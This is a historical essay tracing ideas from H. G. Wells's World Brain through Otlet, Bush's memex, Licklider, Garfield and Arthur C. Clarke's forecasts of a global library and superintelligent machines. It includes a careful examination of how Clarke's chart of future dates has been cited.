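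This description fits Wells only in part. He called the process inevitable, but his World Brain was an institution with a staff, which a government could in principle reform or close. The danger of rule by an intellectual elite is more concrete. In *The Open Conspiracy* he had argued for a scientific elite to control education. By 1936 he had become less enthusiastic about experts, and warned that a "professor-ridden world" might be as bad as one run by theologians. He wanted science to rule rather than scientists, but that would still require somebody to announce the findings, and in his scheme the editors would do so.

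Other passages show that he wanted disagreement. He said an encyclopaedia for all mankind could not admit narrow dogmas without also admitting "corrective criticism", and that nothing in the scheme should override the independence of universities or individual scholars. He had travelled to Russia to argue with Stalin and the novelist Maxim Gorky for the "absolute necessity for free discussion", and left thinking Stalin did not know what free discussion meant.

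Wells gave his best answer after *World Brain*, in *The New World Order*. There he called free speech and vigorous publication the things "best worth fighting for", and argued that the more a society was collectivised, the more it needed a legal system that embodied the rights of man. Ellis counts Wells's campaign for human rights as a key contribution to the United Nations declaration of 1948. A legal right protects even critics whom the editors dislike, whereas the safeguards in *World Brain* depend on the editors' good will. But it would not oblige a monopoly encyclopaedia to print what the critics wrote.

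### The global brain and Wikipedia

In 1996 and 1997 the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system with no central editor. In papers that did not cite Wells, they expected the World Wide Web to develop into a global brain, a decentralised, self-organising intelligence made of networked people and computers. Heylighen suggested that the web could learn from its users much as a brain strengthens the connections it uses. Software would strengthen a link each time readers followed it and weaken links that readers ignored. If many readers went from one page to a second and then to a third, the software would add a direct link from the first to the third.

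This avoids several of Wells's difficulties. Nobody has to recruit thousands of scholars or choose a headquarters, and no faction can control the whole system by taking over one editorial board. Readers index the material as they read, and a farmer beside the disputed river can publish what the official survey missed.

But a strong link shows only that many people followed it. If the upstream state has ten times as many readers, its account of the river may become the easiest to find, whether or not it is true. Nobody in a self-organising network has a central editor's duty to compare contradictory pages and answer for the result. Each country's readers may also strengthen the links between pages they already agree with, leaving the network with two accounts of the river instead of a common one. Decentralisation also leaves some control in place, since somebody writes the rules that strengthen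 and weaken the links.

Wells's hope for peace reappears in some accounts of the global brain. A summary of Heylighen's later history of the idea, on organism.earth's *Herbert George Wells* page, says that people can "overcome conflicts" by building a collective intelligence. A dispute over a river's water is as much of a problem for this version as for Wells's, because a network can learn which pages people want without learning who should have the water.

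Wikipedia combines features of both designs. Almost anyone can edit it, as in a decentralised network, but every editor has to follow common rules. Joseph Reagle, in *Good Faith Collaboration* (2010), a study of Wikipedia's culture, compares its rule of neutrality with Wells's demands for openness to criticism, scepticism about myths and resistance to propaganda. The rule requires editors to represent significant views "fairly, proportionately, and without bias". Reagle is right that Wells also wanted opposing views presented together. But Wells wanted his encyclopaedia to reconcile those views and to favour a world community, and Wikipedia's rule requires neither. Under this rule, an article on the river would set out both governments' claims without trying to reconcile them.

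## From a store of knowledge to a machine that answers

In Wells's plan, cameras and film preserved the documents and the staff did everything else. Over the next thirty years, other writers gave more of the work to machines, though they differed about which parts. The work included storing records so that they survive, finding the right record when someone needs it, combining material from separate records, and reasoning to a conclusion that none of the records states.

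Suppose a patient takes drug A every day and a doctor wants to add drug B. Nobody has published anything about the two together, but one paper reports that A halves the body's clearance of a certain group of drugs, and a paper from a different laboratory reports that B belongs to this group. Clearance is the volume of blood that the body frees of a drug in a day. On a steady dose, a drug's concentration in the blood settles at the daily dose divided by the clearance, so halving the clearance of B doubles its concentration.

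A library with both papers has all the information needed for this answer, but somebody still has to find the papers, compare them, do the division, and decide whether twice the usual concentration would harm this patient.

### Finding the page: Otlet and Bush

Paul Otlet (1868–1944), a Belgian bibliographer and pacifist, began working on the problem long before Wells. Between 1895 and 1935 he built a library of reference cards that he hoped would contain every known fact, according to History Workshop's *The Universe, Seen From An Armchair*. By his own count in 1935, its index of publications held 15 million cards and was a fifth complete, which implies a full index of about 75 million.

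*Visions of Xanadu* (Rayward, 1998) describes how Otlet and his colleagues put pieces of text on cards or separate sheets, following what they called the monographic principle. They arranged the cards by the Universal Decimal Classification, a scheme that gives each subject a number. Once a passage was on its own card, a clerk could file it beside a passage from another book.

In 1934 Otlet imagined a desk with no books on it, only a screen and a telephone. The books would be in an immense building elsewhere. The reader would ask a question by telephone, and the page with the answer would appear on the screen. The screen could show up to ten documents at once, and a loudspeaker would supply any sound. *Paul Otlet and the birth of networked information* quotes his description.

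The English version doesn't identify who chooses the page. The French, which *HyperOtlet* prints, uses the pronoun *on*, so "someone" makes the page appear. Otlet presumably meant the building's staff, since no machine of 1934 could have understood a telephoned question. If the doctor telephoned about A and B, a good librarian might put both papers on a divided screen. The equipment would store and transmit the papers, the librarian would find them, and the doctor would do the rest. *HyperOtlet* objects to the common description of Otlet as a precursor of the internet. It instead credits him with imagining new formats beyond the book and access to information at a distance, which fits the passage better.

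Vannevar Bush wanted a machine to do the librarian's work. He had already worked on one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1938 and 1940, a "rapid selector" for retrieving business records. Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded* reports that Eastman Kodak and the National Cash Register company helped pay for it, and that Bush seemed unaware of an earlier invention that a man named Goldberg had patented in the United States in 1931.

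By 1945 Bush thought storage was nearly solved. If film could shrink a page a hundredfold in each direction, a million volumes would fit into one end of a desk. But he wrote that "the prime action of use is selection", and he thought people did this badly. Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics had been in print for a generation before they reached anyone able to extend them. Bush blamed indexes, in which each item is in one place and the reader has to go back to the beginning to look for the next. The mind, he wrote, goes straight from one item to an associated one.

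The memex would imitate this with trails. Its owner projects two documents side by side and taps a key. The machine marks each with a code word and a pattern of dots that a photocell can read, so that a button under either document brings up the other. A document can belong to any number of trails. The owner can also photograph a whole trail for a friend to insert in another memex. Bush expected that encyclopaedias would come with trails already in them, and that a new profession of trail blazers would make more. In one of his examples, a physician puzzled by a patient's reactions calls up the trail from an earlier case and runs through similar case histories.

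If anyone has already linked the papers on A and B, the doctor can have both on the desk in seconds. If nobody has, the memex holds them as two unconnected pieces of film, and the doctor must guess that they exist before looking each one up in the ordinary index. The memex can therefore only preserve and repeat combinations that people have made.

The logic machine Bush described elsewhere in the essay could have taken the next step. If someone fed it the premises that A halves the clearance of every drug in the group and that B is in the group, it would produce the conclusion that A halves the clearance of B at the turn of a crank. But Bush did not connect this machine to the memex, so a person would have to read the papers and extract the premises. Bush regarded selecting them as creative work.

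### Machines that calculate and answer: Berkeley and Licklider

Edmund Berkeley worked in Harvard's computing laboratory as a naval officer for ten months in 1945 and 1946. In *Giant brains; or, Machines that think*, Berkeley (1949) argued that thinking in the brain is essentially "storing information and then referring to it", and that machines can think because they can do this too. He wrote that a person who looks up 305 Main Street on a map of Kalamazoo is thinking, and so is a machine that searches a list of the city's blocks for the same address. He also counted calculating and choosing between two procedures as thinking.

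Berkeley wrote that no existing machine could make a bright guess, work out all its own instructions or interpret a complicated situation, though a fox could do all three. He expected later machines to manage most of these tasks. Logic machines already existed, and he gave a chapter to one, the Kalin-Burkhart Logical-Truth Calculator.

Berkeley imagined an automatic library that would develop in three stages, which he illustrated with a recipe. At first, the user dials "making biscuits" and a film catalogue stops at the names of three or four suitable books. Later, the machine also holds the books and delivers a copy of the recipe. Finally, the library supplies a magnetic tape that controls an automatic cooker in the user's kitchen, and the user gets biscuits without reading anything. He gave no dates for these stages, but he thought that machines that could tell people where to find things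 in libraries would probably exist "in a few years".

The doctor who dialled A and B would get a list of books at the first stage and copies of pages at the second. The equivalent of the biscuit tape would be a program, written by a pharmacologist, that calculates the new concentration of B from the clearance figures. The machine would then do some reasoning, but by a rule that an expert had worked out beforehand. Berkeley thought much of what people call judgement was of this kind, and described a judgement as a rule for a case in which it is hard to state all the factors. That may be true, but a doctor whose frail patient takes six other medicines needs help because nobody has managed to state all the factors in such a case.

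For part of 1957, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who worked for the engineering consultants Bolt Beranek and Newman, recorded what he did in the hours he regarded as work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to put six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He studied only himself and admitted that he might not be typical, so the percentage is weak evidence about anyone else.

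He proposed leaving the clerical work to computers. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn each hypothesis into a model, test it against data and display the results. In the drug case, the doctor suggests that A slows the liver's removal of B, and the computer plots the concentration of B over the next two weeks at several doses. The computer does much of the combining and some of the reasoning, but the doctor must first suggest the hypothesis.

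Licklider recommended finding stored information with trie memory, a design by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. The user enters a name one letter at a time, and each letter leads to the place in memory where the machine looks up the next. A nine-letter drug name takes nine steps whether the memory contains a hundred drugs or a hundred thousand. This works well for a doctor who knows the drug's name. Licklider saw that people would also need to retrieve information by its pattern, but said little about how.

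He proposed storing figures and references in the computer and leaving the rest in books, because storing any appreciable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the day, billions of dollars. The doctor's computer would have the clearance of B, but it might not have the paragraph warning that all the volunteers were healthy and young.

Licklider thought that a "thinking center", combining the functions of a library with a computer that many people could use at once, might exist in 10 or 15 years, between 1970 and 1975. A study group on the future needs of the Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He thought this left five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He was willing to concede that machines would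 dominate thinking in the distant future.

In 1961 the Council on Library Resources, which the Ford Foundation had set up, engaged Licklider's firm to study the library of the future. The study resulted in his book *Libraries of the Future*, published in 1965. At the Council's suggestion, he took the year 2000 as his target. This was more a planning date than a forecast, since he wrote that whether the great advances came would depend strongly on the goals societies set.

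By now Licklider was ready to give up the book. He complained of the "passiveness" of the printed page, because a book cannot search itself or compare its figures with those in another book. He wanted what he called procognitive systems, which would process information for people as well as show it to them. *J. C. R. Licklider* (dusan, 2013) quotes his description of the future desk as a display-and-control station, connected to the system by a cable from a wall socket. He limited the scheme to material that could be "rephrased without significant loss", which included most of science and law but excluded works of art.

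With such a system, the doctor could ask for every drug that the body clears in the same way as B, then have the computer list those that affect this clearance. A would be on the list even if she had not suspected it. But the users, or programmers working for them, would still have to specify and check the procedure. The study's experiments included two question-answering programs and work on the grammatical analysis of English, which a computer would need to take facts from ordinary prose.

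Licklider's connection to Bush was looser than Campbell-Kelly suggests by placing both men in a line of descent from Wells. Licklider had often heard of the memex, but he read Bush's essay only after a colleague noticed that it was missing from his references. He then dedicated the book to Bush.

### An index made from other people's references

Eugene Garfield, who ran the Institute for Scientific Information in Philadelphia, named Wells as his inspiration. He opened his 1964 *Science* article on the Science Citation Index with Wells's "magnificent, if premature, plea" for a world information centre, and called the index "a forerunner of the World Brain".

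Garfield wanted to bypass the people who assign subject headings. One of his examples was an important 1963 paper on seasonal variations in birth, which a leading medical index listed under "Periodicity", where hardly anyone interested in births would look. American lawyers had *Shepard's Citations*, which listed the later cases that had cited an earlier one. Garfield made the same kind of index for science, in which a reader looks up an old paper and finds the newer papers that cite it. Computers kept the citations on magnetic tape, which the company used to print the index as books.

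The index can connect the doctor's two papers even if neither mentions the other. If both cite the same older study of the liver, she can look up that study and find them listed together, whatever subject headings a librarian gave them. If they have no reference in common, the index won't connect them. She also has to know of one relevant paper to start from, and a citation doesn't show whether the later author agreed with the earlier one. Scientists made the connections when they wrote their references, and Garfield's computers collected them.

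This was very different from an encyclopaedia that summarised and compared the world's knowledge, but Garfield remained loyal to Wells. In *From the World Brain to the Informatorium* (1999), he said he had always given Wells priority over Bush, and that in 1981 he had commissioned a holographic etching called "The World Brain", which was in the institute's lobby.

| Proposal | Storing | Finding | Combining | Reasoning |
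|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otlet's centre, 1934 | Books and cards | Staff | Staff and reader | Reader |
| Bush's memex, 1945 | Machine | Machine, by index or trail | People make the links; machine repeats them | Reader |
| Berkeley's automatic library, 1949 | Machine | Machine | Reader, or a program that an expert has written | Reader, or a program that an expert has written |
| Licklider's partnership, 1960 | Machine for figures and references; books for the rest | Machine and user | Machine, once the user has a hypothesis | Shared |
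| Garfield's index, 1964 | Machine, citations only | Reader, in an index that a machine compiled | Scientists, through their references | Reader |
| Licklider's procognitive system, 1965 | Machine | Machine | Machine, by procedures that people specify | Shared |

### Does a large enough store become intelligent?

In every scheme that gave a machine some of the reasoning, people first supplied the rule or procedure. Yet readers of these proposals can easily come to believe that a store of knowledge will start to think once it is large and fast enough. Wells's name for his organisation encourages this belief, as does Clarke's later sequence of a World Library followed by a World Brain. Otlet wrote in 1935 that people would need no documents if they became part of an omniscient being. *Paul Otlet and the Ultimate Prospect of Documentation* relates such ideas to transhumanism, the hope that technology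 will take people beyond their natural limits, but recommends reading his boldest projections in the context of his time.

Berkeley's own figures count against the belief. He calculated that a brain could hold 10 billion units of information if each nerve stored one. He put the Library of Congress at 100 trillion, 10,000 times as much, yet the library does not think. He could have replied that a library lacks a quick way of referring to its contents. But even a perfect finding machine would only return pages that someone had written, and none of them contains the doctor's answer.

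A store of ready answers grows far faster than the knowledge needed to produce them. Writing down in advance how 1,000 drugs interact would mean checking 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. With a list of how the body clears each drug and how each one affects the clearance of others, anyone who understood the rule could work out many of these cases as they came up.

Licklider mentioned a program by Herbert Gelernter that needed no library and proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, making similar mistakes. But it would have been useless to the doctor, because it contained no information about drugs. A machine that could help her needed both the facts and a way to draw conclusions from them, and before 1970 nobody could show how the ability to draw conclusions might arise from the facts.

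One reason was that the facts were in ordinary prose, while the reasoning programs needed premises in exact symbols, so people had to translate between them. Licklider thought that the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle. Even after translation, a machine would have to choose which facts to combine, a choice Bush had left to people. A million statements form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all useless. Copying the brain was no help either, because nobody knew how its nerves were connected, as Berkeley admitted.

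No one could build a huge store to see what would happen, either. Berkeley estimated that the Library of Congress would have filled the main memories of about 85 million IBM 7090 computers.

Berkeley came closest to describing a method. He imagined an "automatic recognizer" that would count how often features occurred, sort them into patterns and adjust itself until the patterns matched. He thought it might work out the rules of a dead language, such as Etruscan, from the surviving texts. But he did not explain how a machine that found the patterns in a language would reach conclusions about drugs or anything else.

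Language models have since provided one route that none of these writers described. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous store of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. Models trained this way, usually with further practice at solving problems, can draw conclusions that no document in the store contains.

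## Clarke's two stages: a World Library, then a World Brain

In his best-known forecast on this subject, as people usually repeat it, Arthur C. Clarke predicted in *Profiles of the Future* that what Wells called the World Brain would arrive in two stages. The first was a World Library, which people would reach from terminals at home by 2000, at least in the developed countries. The second, by 2100, was a superintelligent computer that would contain the library and work with people on the world's problems. In this version, Clarke also suggested that the American and Soviet governments, after learning to cooperate, should house the computer in their old war rooms.

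Clarke certainly printed some of this, but the rest is hard to find in his work. The usual citation is to page 233 of the first American edition of *Profiles of the Future*. That edition had 234 pages and ended with a chart of future inventions, so page 233 is almost certainly part of the chart. The citation also links to a search of the book for "World Brain 2100", apparently to find an entry and its date. In 2010 another reader searched the book for Wells's World Brain and found nothing. A search can miss words printed inside a chart, so this doesn't count against the entry, but it would be less likely to miss several paragraphs about Wells.

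### The Chart of the Future

The University of Liverpool holds a copy of the London edition and catalogues the chart as *Time chart full* (Clarke, 1962). The chart covers both past and future. *We are on a road to somewhere*, an article in the British trade magazine *The Engineer*, explains that Clarke named the main technologies he expected in each decade up to 2100, in fields such as transport, communication, manufacturing, biology and physics. A member of an online pilots' forum, tinerj, copied out fifteen of the entries, each only a few words long. Four of them concern libraries and thinking machines.

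| Entry | Date according to tinerj | Date according to The Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2000 | Late 1990s |
| Global library | 2010 | 2005 |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 | Not mentioned |
| World brain | 2100 | Not mentioned |

Other readers of the chart give 2000 for the global library, as the usual account does. The three dates would be consistent if Clarke ruled a line for each decade and printed this entry between the lines for 2000 and 2010. One reader would then have chosen the earlier line, another the later line, and a third the midpoint. The same explanation fits the dates for artificial intelligence, since an entry between 1990 and 2000 could be read as either "the late 1990s" or 2000. If tinerj always chose the later line, Clarke may have meant the 2070s for machines that exceed human intelligence and the 2090s for the World Brain.

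Both readers probably used an early version of the chart, so different editions seem a less likely explanation for the differing dates. tinerj lists planetary landings for 1980, and The Engineer mentions the languages of whales and dolphins, which Clarke expected people to decipher in the 1970s. Clarke is unlikely to have kept either prediction when he updated the chart in 1999. Neither source is entirely reliable, however, since tinerj dates the book to 1960 and The Engineer dates the chart to 1958, though the book came out in 1962.

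The book had four main editions, in 1962, 1973, 1982 and 1999. The online bibliography Author Wars has separate records for Clarke's *Chart of the Future* (1962) and his *Chart of the Future (Millennium Edition)* (1999), which suggests that he revised the chart for the last edition. Under the 1962 chart it lists a Bantam paperback at 60 cents and a Holt, Rinehart and Winston hardback at $15.95, a price that suggests a much later printing. The original chart may therefore have stayed in the book through at least one of the revisions before 1999. But neither record lists the chart's entries, and the date the chart gave for the World Brain in the 1973, 1982 and 1999 editions remains uncertain.

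Even Clarke's early chart doesn't quite describe two stages, because it includes two steps besides the global library and the World Brain. Artificial intelligence comes slightly before the library, or at about the same time, so Clarke cannot have thought that the first thinking machines would grow out of a finished library. Machines then overtake people about twenty years before the World Brain appears. The dates also don't show that the World Brain would contain the library. Interstellar probes come after the library too, and the library isn't part of them.

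Readers also merge the two entries. For example, tinerj says the global library and the World Brain both bring the internet to mind, although Clarke placed them about ninety years apart.

### The library in Clarke's prose

Clarke wrote much more about the library than the chart had room for. The chapter "Voices from the Sky" is about communications satellites, which he had proposed in 1945 as a way of relaying radio and television around the world. Its first step towards a library is an "orbital post office", in which a single satellite would carry all the letters between Europe and America as facsimiles. The orbital newspaper would follow perhaps ten years later, and readers would call it up on a television set and print it at home if they wanted to keep it. People would then use the same circuits to get copies of any document "from central libraries and information banks", whether Magna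 Carta or the current timetable for flights to the Moon. Books might arrive this way too, in a very different format.

This passage dates from the early 1960s. In the 1999 edition, as *Quotes* reproduces it, Clarke says he reprinted the 1962 chapter with only small corrections. The Rough Type blog post *Don’t say you weren’t warned* quotes the passage with "pocket-books" where the 1999 text has "paperbacks", so the blogger evidently used an older copy.

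A fuller description appeared in the magazine *Horizon* early in 1962, in an essay Clarke adapted from a lecture to an astronautical congress. In the essay, since reprinted as *Foreseeing the Future*, Clarke (1962) proposed a "Central Library, or Memory Bank" as a permanent part of the world's communications network. A reader would dial a number, and the memory bank would send the document via the nearest satellite to the reader's screen. The reader could keep a copy in a small electronic library at home. For his American audience, Clarke used the Declaration of Independence as his example instead of Magna Carta.

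Clarke thought storage was nearly solved. Somebody had recently announced a device that could hold everything people had written in the last ten thousand years in a six-foot cube. Clarke called encoding and indexing it all a "staggering" problem, but said people would have to solve it "before our libraries collapse under the weight of their books". Like Wells's claim that the world had to pull its mind together, this is an argument from need. It has the same weakness, since libraries might have coped by discarding some books.

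In the essay, the reader already knows which document to ask for. By about 1970, in an article for a magazine of the California Institute of Technology, Clarke had made the numbers 20 or 30 digits long. Twenty digits could number a hundred billion billion items, more than 20 billion for each person then alive, so he presumably wanted the numbers to record the subject as well, as Otlet's classification did. He didn't say how the reader would find the right number. He did notice a similar gap in another of his inventions, the wristwatch telephone, and said people always forgot it would need a wristwatch telephone directory.

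That remark comes from a speech Clarke gave in 1976 at the telephone's centenary celebrations, sponsored by AT&T and MIT. A magazine reprinted it the next year as *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone* (Clarke, 1977). By then he was less sure that people would enjoy having everything. They might solve "the impossible problem of selection by selecting nothing", as he did when he walked past his unopened set of the Great Books of the Western World. He said all human knowledge would now fit in a shoe box, some six or seven hundred times smaller than the cube of 1962. The difficulty was getting it out again, since anything misfiled would be lost for good. He knew about indexing from the couple of years he had spent classifying the world's physics publications for *Physics Abstracts*.

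Clarke wondered whether every family would own a shoe box or whether everyone would use a central one over a fast connection, and guessed that people would have both. As a compromise, he proposed an electronic encyclopaedia the size of a hardback book. Every few months its owner would plug it in, dial a number and have the contents updated overnight. Wells had wanted a staff to keep his volumes up to date by replacing them one at a time.

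Looking back in 1999, Clarke wrote that in 1962 he would have believed in a book-sized object that held a whole library. But if someone had told him that he could instantly find any page or word in it, and display it in dozens of typefaces, he would have protested that "no imaginable technology could perform such a feat". He had forgotten, or was ignoring, how confident he had been about retrieval in *Horizon*. The two statements are compatible if he had imagined only fetching a document by its number, and not searching the words inside every document, which is much closer to what a reasoning machine would need.

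The qualification about developed countries doesn't fit these texts well. In *Horizon* the library is open to "any man on Earth who knows how to dial the right numbers", and Clarke expected satellites to have their greatest political and cultural influence in poor countries. In the 1976 speech he was angry with city intellectuals who thought Indian villagers would be better off without the world's news and knowledge. The chart entry reads "global library", so whoever added the qualification did not take it from there, though Clarke may well have accepted that rich countries would get the library first.

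### The missing war rooms

Neither the war rooms nor a World Brain appears in the *Horizon* essay, the Caltech article, the 1968 *Playboy* essay or the telephone speech, where Clarke put his machines elsewhere. In "Voices from the Sky", half the world's business passes through memory banks under the Arizona desert, the Mongolian steppes or "whatever land is cheap and useless for any other purpose". In *Playboy*, he placed the ultraintelligent machines in the deep sea or in orbit.

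Clarke could still have made the suggestion in another chapter of *Profiles of the Future*, in one of the revised editions or in a different work. If it is his, he probably made it before the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. A chart of short entries is an unlikely place for the suggestion, so page 233 is probably the wrong citation.

It would have been in character for Clarke to imagine the superpowers giving up their war rooms to a shared computer. He thought that the railway and the telegraph had made the United States possible, and that jet aircraft and satellites would do the same for the planet. In a 1971 speech at the State Department, which he quoted in the telephone address, he called the result the "United States of Earth". Around 1970 he hoped that international bodies such as Intelsat, which about seventy countries had formed to run communications satellites, would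 keep growing until their staff found to their surprise that they were running the world. When he spoke in 1976, an American satellite was about to stop broadcasting lessons to Indian villages, and he had been hinting to friends in Moscow that Soviet satellites might take over.

The plan would need some explaining, because war rooms in two countries make at least two installations, while the usual account describes a single computer. Each installation might hold a full copy, as Wells wanted for his films, in which case either country could leave and keep a World Brain of its own. Alternatively, each might depend on the other, so that neither government could use the machine alone.

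Clarke definitely published some parts of the forecast. He described the library on home screens in several essays, and his chart includes a global library, machines that exceed human intelligence and a World Brain. The claim that people would work with the machine has some support, because the chapter on machines in *Profiles of the Future* allows for "a brief Golden Age" in which people take pride in their new partners. But Clarke expected this partnership to end, and his chart doesn't describe it as the World Brain's purpose. Three other parts still need a passage in Clarke's own words: the statement that the library would become a section of the brain, the list of world problems, and the war rooms.

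### A chart of dates in a book that disclaimed them

The chart at the end of the book is odd given Clarke's introduction, where he wrote that he was concerned "with what, not with when", and that for his purposes it did not matter whether people achieved something "in ten years, or in ten thousand". At least part of this disclaimer seems to date from the early text, since Rough Type quotes the sentence about defining the boundaries of possible futures from the same old copy.

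He also warned that many of the book's ideas contradicted one another. Perfect communication would discourage travel, for example, and effortless travel would leave people with less reason to communicate. He therefore described each possibility "as if the other did not exist". The chart then put all these possibilities on one calendar. Reading it as a single consistent future, with each entry preparing for the next, contradicts Clarke's warning about the book.

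The last dates are also hard to reconcile with his rule that people could achieve any possible feat within a hundred years. Counting from 1962, the rule gives 2062 at the latest, but the chart puts machines exceeding human intelligence at 2080 and the World Brain at 2100. If Clarke wrote the rule for the 1999 edition, it gives 2099, only a year before the chart's last date, but then it can't explain why he originally chose the dates.

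His other dates for thinking machines vary so much that the chart's 2080 cannot have been a settled opinion.

| Where Clarke gave the date | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chart, 1962 | Machine intelligence exceeds ours | 2080 |
| *Profiles of the Future*, chapter on machines | Machines more intelligent and more versatile than people | Possibly "in the very near future" |
| Film script, 1964 to 1968 | A computer like HAL | 1992 |
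| Caltech magazine, about 1970 | Ultraintelligent machines | Probably by 2001 |
| List of dates, 2001 | Artificial intelligence reaches human levels | 2020 |

HAL is the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film that Clarke wrote with its director, Stanley Kubrick. Clarke said in 1999 that the film's date of 1992 had seemed reasonable while they were working on the script, but he admitted that such a computer had proved far harder to build than artificial intelligence enthusiasts had imagined. His Caltech article is more plainly a forecast than a date in a film is. In it he named ultraintelligent machines and contact with intelligent life elsewhere as developments that would make any other prediction meaningless. He said that nobody knew when either would happen, but in the same paragraph he gave 2001 as the probable date for the machines.

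In the roughly eight years between the chart and that article, Clarke moved his date for machines cleverer than people 79 years earlier. I. J. Good's work may have influenced the change, because Clarke had read Good by 1968 and now used Good's word for the machines. The list of 2001 is weaker evidence of what Clarke expected. Kurzweil reproduces it in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, where the entry for human-level machines appears alongside predictions that Prince Harry would fly in space in 2013 and that Clarke would spend his hundredth birthday in orbit. Clarke was having fun with the list, and he may have been doing the same with the 1962 chart.

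His publishers took the chart's most distant predictions more seriously. In advertising *Profiles of the Future*, they promised machines "more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings" by 2100.

Clarke's date for the library changed less, mostly because he seldom gave one outside the chart. In *Horizon* he allowed a decade or so for the orbital post office and half a century for printed newspapers to disappear, which would be about 2012. Around 1970 he expected a communications console in the home within ten years, but said only that people would "ultimately" plug it in to a global electronic library. These hints are consistent with a library early in the twenty-first century. In a 1999 postscript to "Voices from the Sky", he said that virtually everything in the chapter had come true, and much sooner than he had expected.

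### From the library to the brain

The World Library has been described as a section of the World Brain, which is a sensible idea of how the two might fit together. A machine that reasons about famine or disease needs facts, and an electronic library would supply them without anyone typing them in. The machine could also consult the library at its own speed. People would still use the library directly for ordinary questions and turn to the brain when no document contained the answer.

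The library Clarke described in 1962 would not have been much use for this. He compared its document storage to video tape and the page on the screen to a page in a microfilm reader, so the memory bank would have held pictures of pages. A computer can store and transmit such pictures without having access to the words in them. In the drug example, a doctor who dialled the right numbers would see both papers on her screen, but the system would contain no statement about either drug that it could process.

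Somebody would first have to turn the pictures into text, and then the machine would have to work out what the text meant. The chart predicts translating machines for 1970, which would need some of the same abilities, but none of the entries that tinerj copied mentions a machine that reads. Clarke could have answered that a machine cleverer than any person would read the pages for itself, as people do. That may be right, but then the library does nothing to make the machine intelligent. The hard step is building a machine that clever, which the chart dates to 2080.

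Clarke also didn't provide anyone to do the work of Wells's editors. His memory bank would keep every document, including mistaken, dishonest and obsolete ones, and deliver whichever one a reader asked for. Readers would have to judge between them. In the second stage, the machine would presumably take over this job and might do it better than a committee, but Clarke didn't explain how it would choose between sources that disagreed or how people could check its choice.

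Clarke also doesn't explain the twenty years between machines that exceed human intelligence and the World Brain. If such machines had a global library to consult in 2080, they could start on the world's problems at once. He may have thought it would take two decades to join many machines into one system covering the planet, or that politics would delay it. He may equally have wanted an impressive final entry for the chart. The story about the war rooms would fit the political explanation, since the computer could not be installed there until the superpowers had left.

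Clarke came closest to joining a library and a superior machine in the Playboy essay. There, the machines make all their knowledge available to people, though much of it may be beyond human understanding. He thought this need not upset anyone, because the New York Public Library already had the same effect on its visitors. But a visitor who struggles with a library book can usually find somebody who understands it. If no person could follow the machines' knowledge, people could still obey the machines' recommendations, but they would have trouble working on them with the machines.

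Clarke had been gloomier still in his *Horizon* essay, published the same year as the chart. He ended it with a Persian legend about a prince who spent decades building a magnificent tomb around his queen's sarcophagus. When the tomb was nearly perfect, the prince decided that the sarcophagus spoiled the design and ordered his architect to take it away. Clarke thought the communications network might become so fast and complex that it had no place for the slow human brain, and that people would have to leave quietly and let the machines communicate with one another.

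## Why Clarke and his contemporaries expected machines to surpass people

Clarke gave his reasons in "The Obsolescence of Man", the chapter of *Profiles of the Future* about thinking machines. It first appeared in *Playboy* in July 1961 under another title, according to the reader's notes in Scrapbox's *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke*. Clarke recalled that scientists had disliked the nickname "giant brains" for the first computers. He thought they should have objected to "giant" rather than "brains", because he saw the machines as dwarf brains and expected them to grow.

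Clarke argues that the brain is a physical device with about ten billion switches. Engineers can make faster switches, and he expects that they will eventually pack them more closely than the brain does. He adds that a machine can do things its designers cannot, and concludes that machines will one day be more intelligent than people.

### Brains as machines

In the chapter, Clarke mostly took it for granted that the brain is a physical device. In his 1968 essay for Playboy, he asked what else it could be. For readers who disagreed, he argued that even if the brain differs fundamentally from anything nonliving, a machine might still do the same work, just as aeroplanes fly better than birds despite being made of very different materials. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original argument, because if the brain isn't a collection of switches, counting its parts won't show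 how large a machine would have to be.

Clarke thought living tissue was a poor engineering material. In the passages that *Quotes* reproduces, he pointed out that the eye is a camera made of water and jelly, which can see only a few letters of a long word sharply at once. He also noted that the body has to grow several billionfold and rebuild itself every few weeks. He cited a calculation by the mathematician John von Neumann that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones, and concluded that a computer as powerful as a brain would not need to be bigger than a matchbox.

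None of this shows how to arrange the parts so that they think, and Clarke admitted that nobody fully understood the brain or expected to in the foreseeable future. I. J. Good offered a partial answer in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a research lecture published by IBM. He suggested that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement. He also expected people to teach it much as they teach a child. Clarke's argument needed some such method, but in the early 1960s nobody knew whether Good's would work. It was a promising choice, since developers did eventually build large neural networks that learn.

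### Ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot

Clarke compared how densely the brain and electronic equipment were packed. By his figures, the brain held ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot, or 100 billion per cubic foot. In the 1950s engineers learned to pack up to 100,000 electronic components into a cubic foot, so the brain was a million times denser. In the 1960s they could pack about a million, which reduced the difference to 100,000 times. By the 1970s, Clarke wrote, they could pack hundreds of millions, and the brain was only a thousand times denser.

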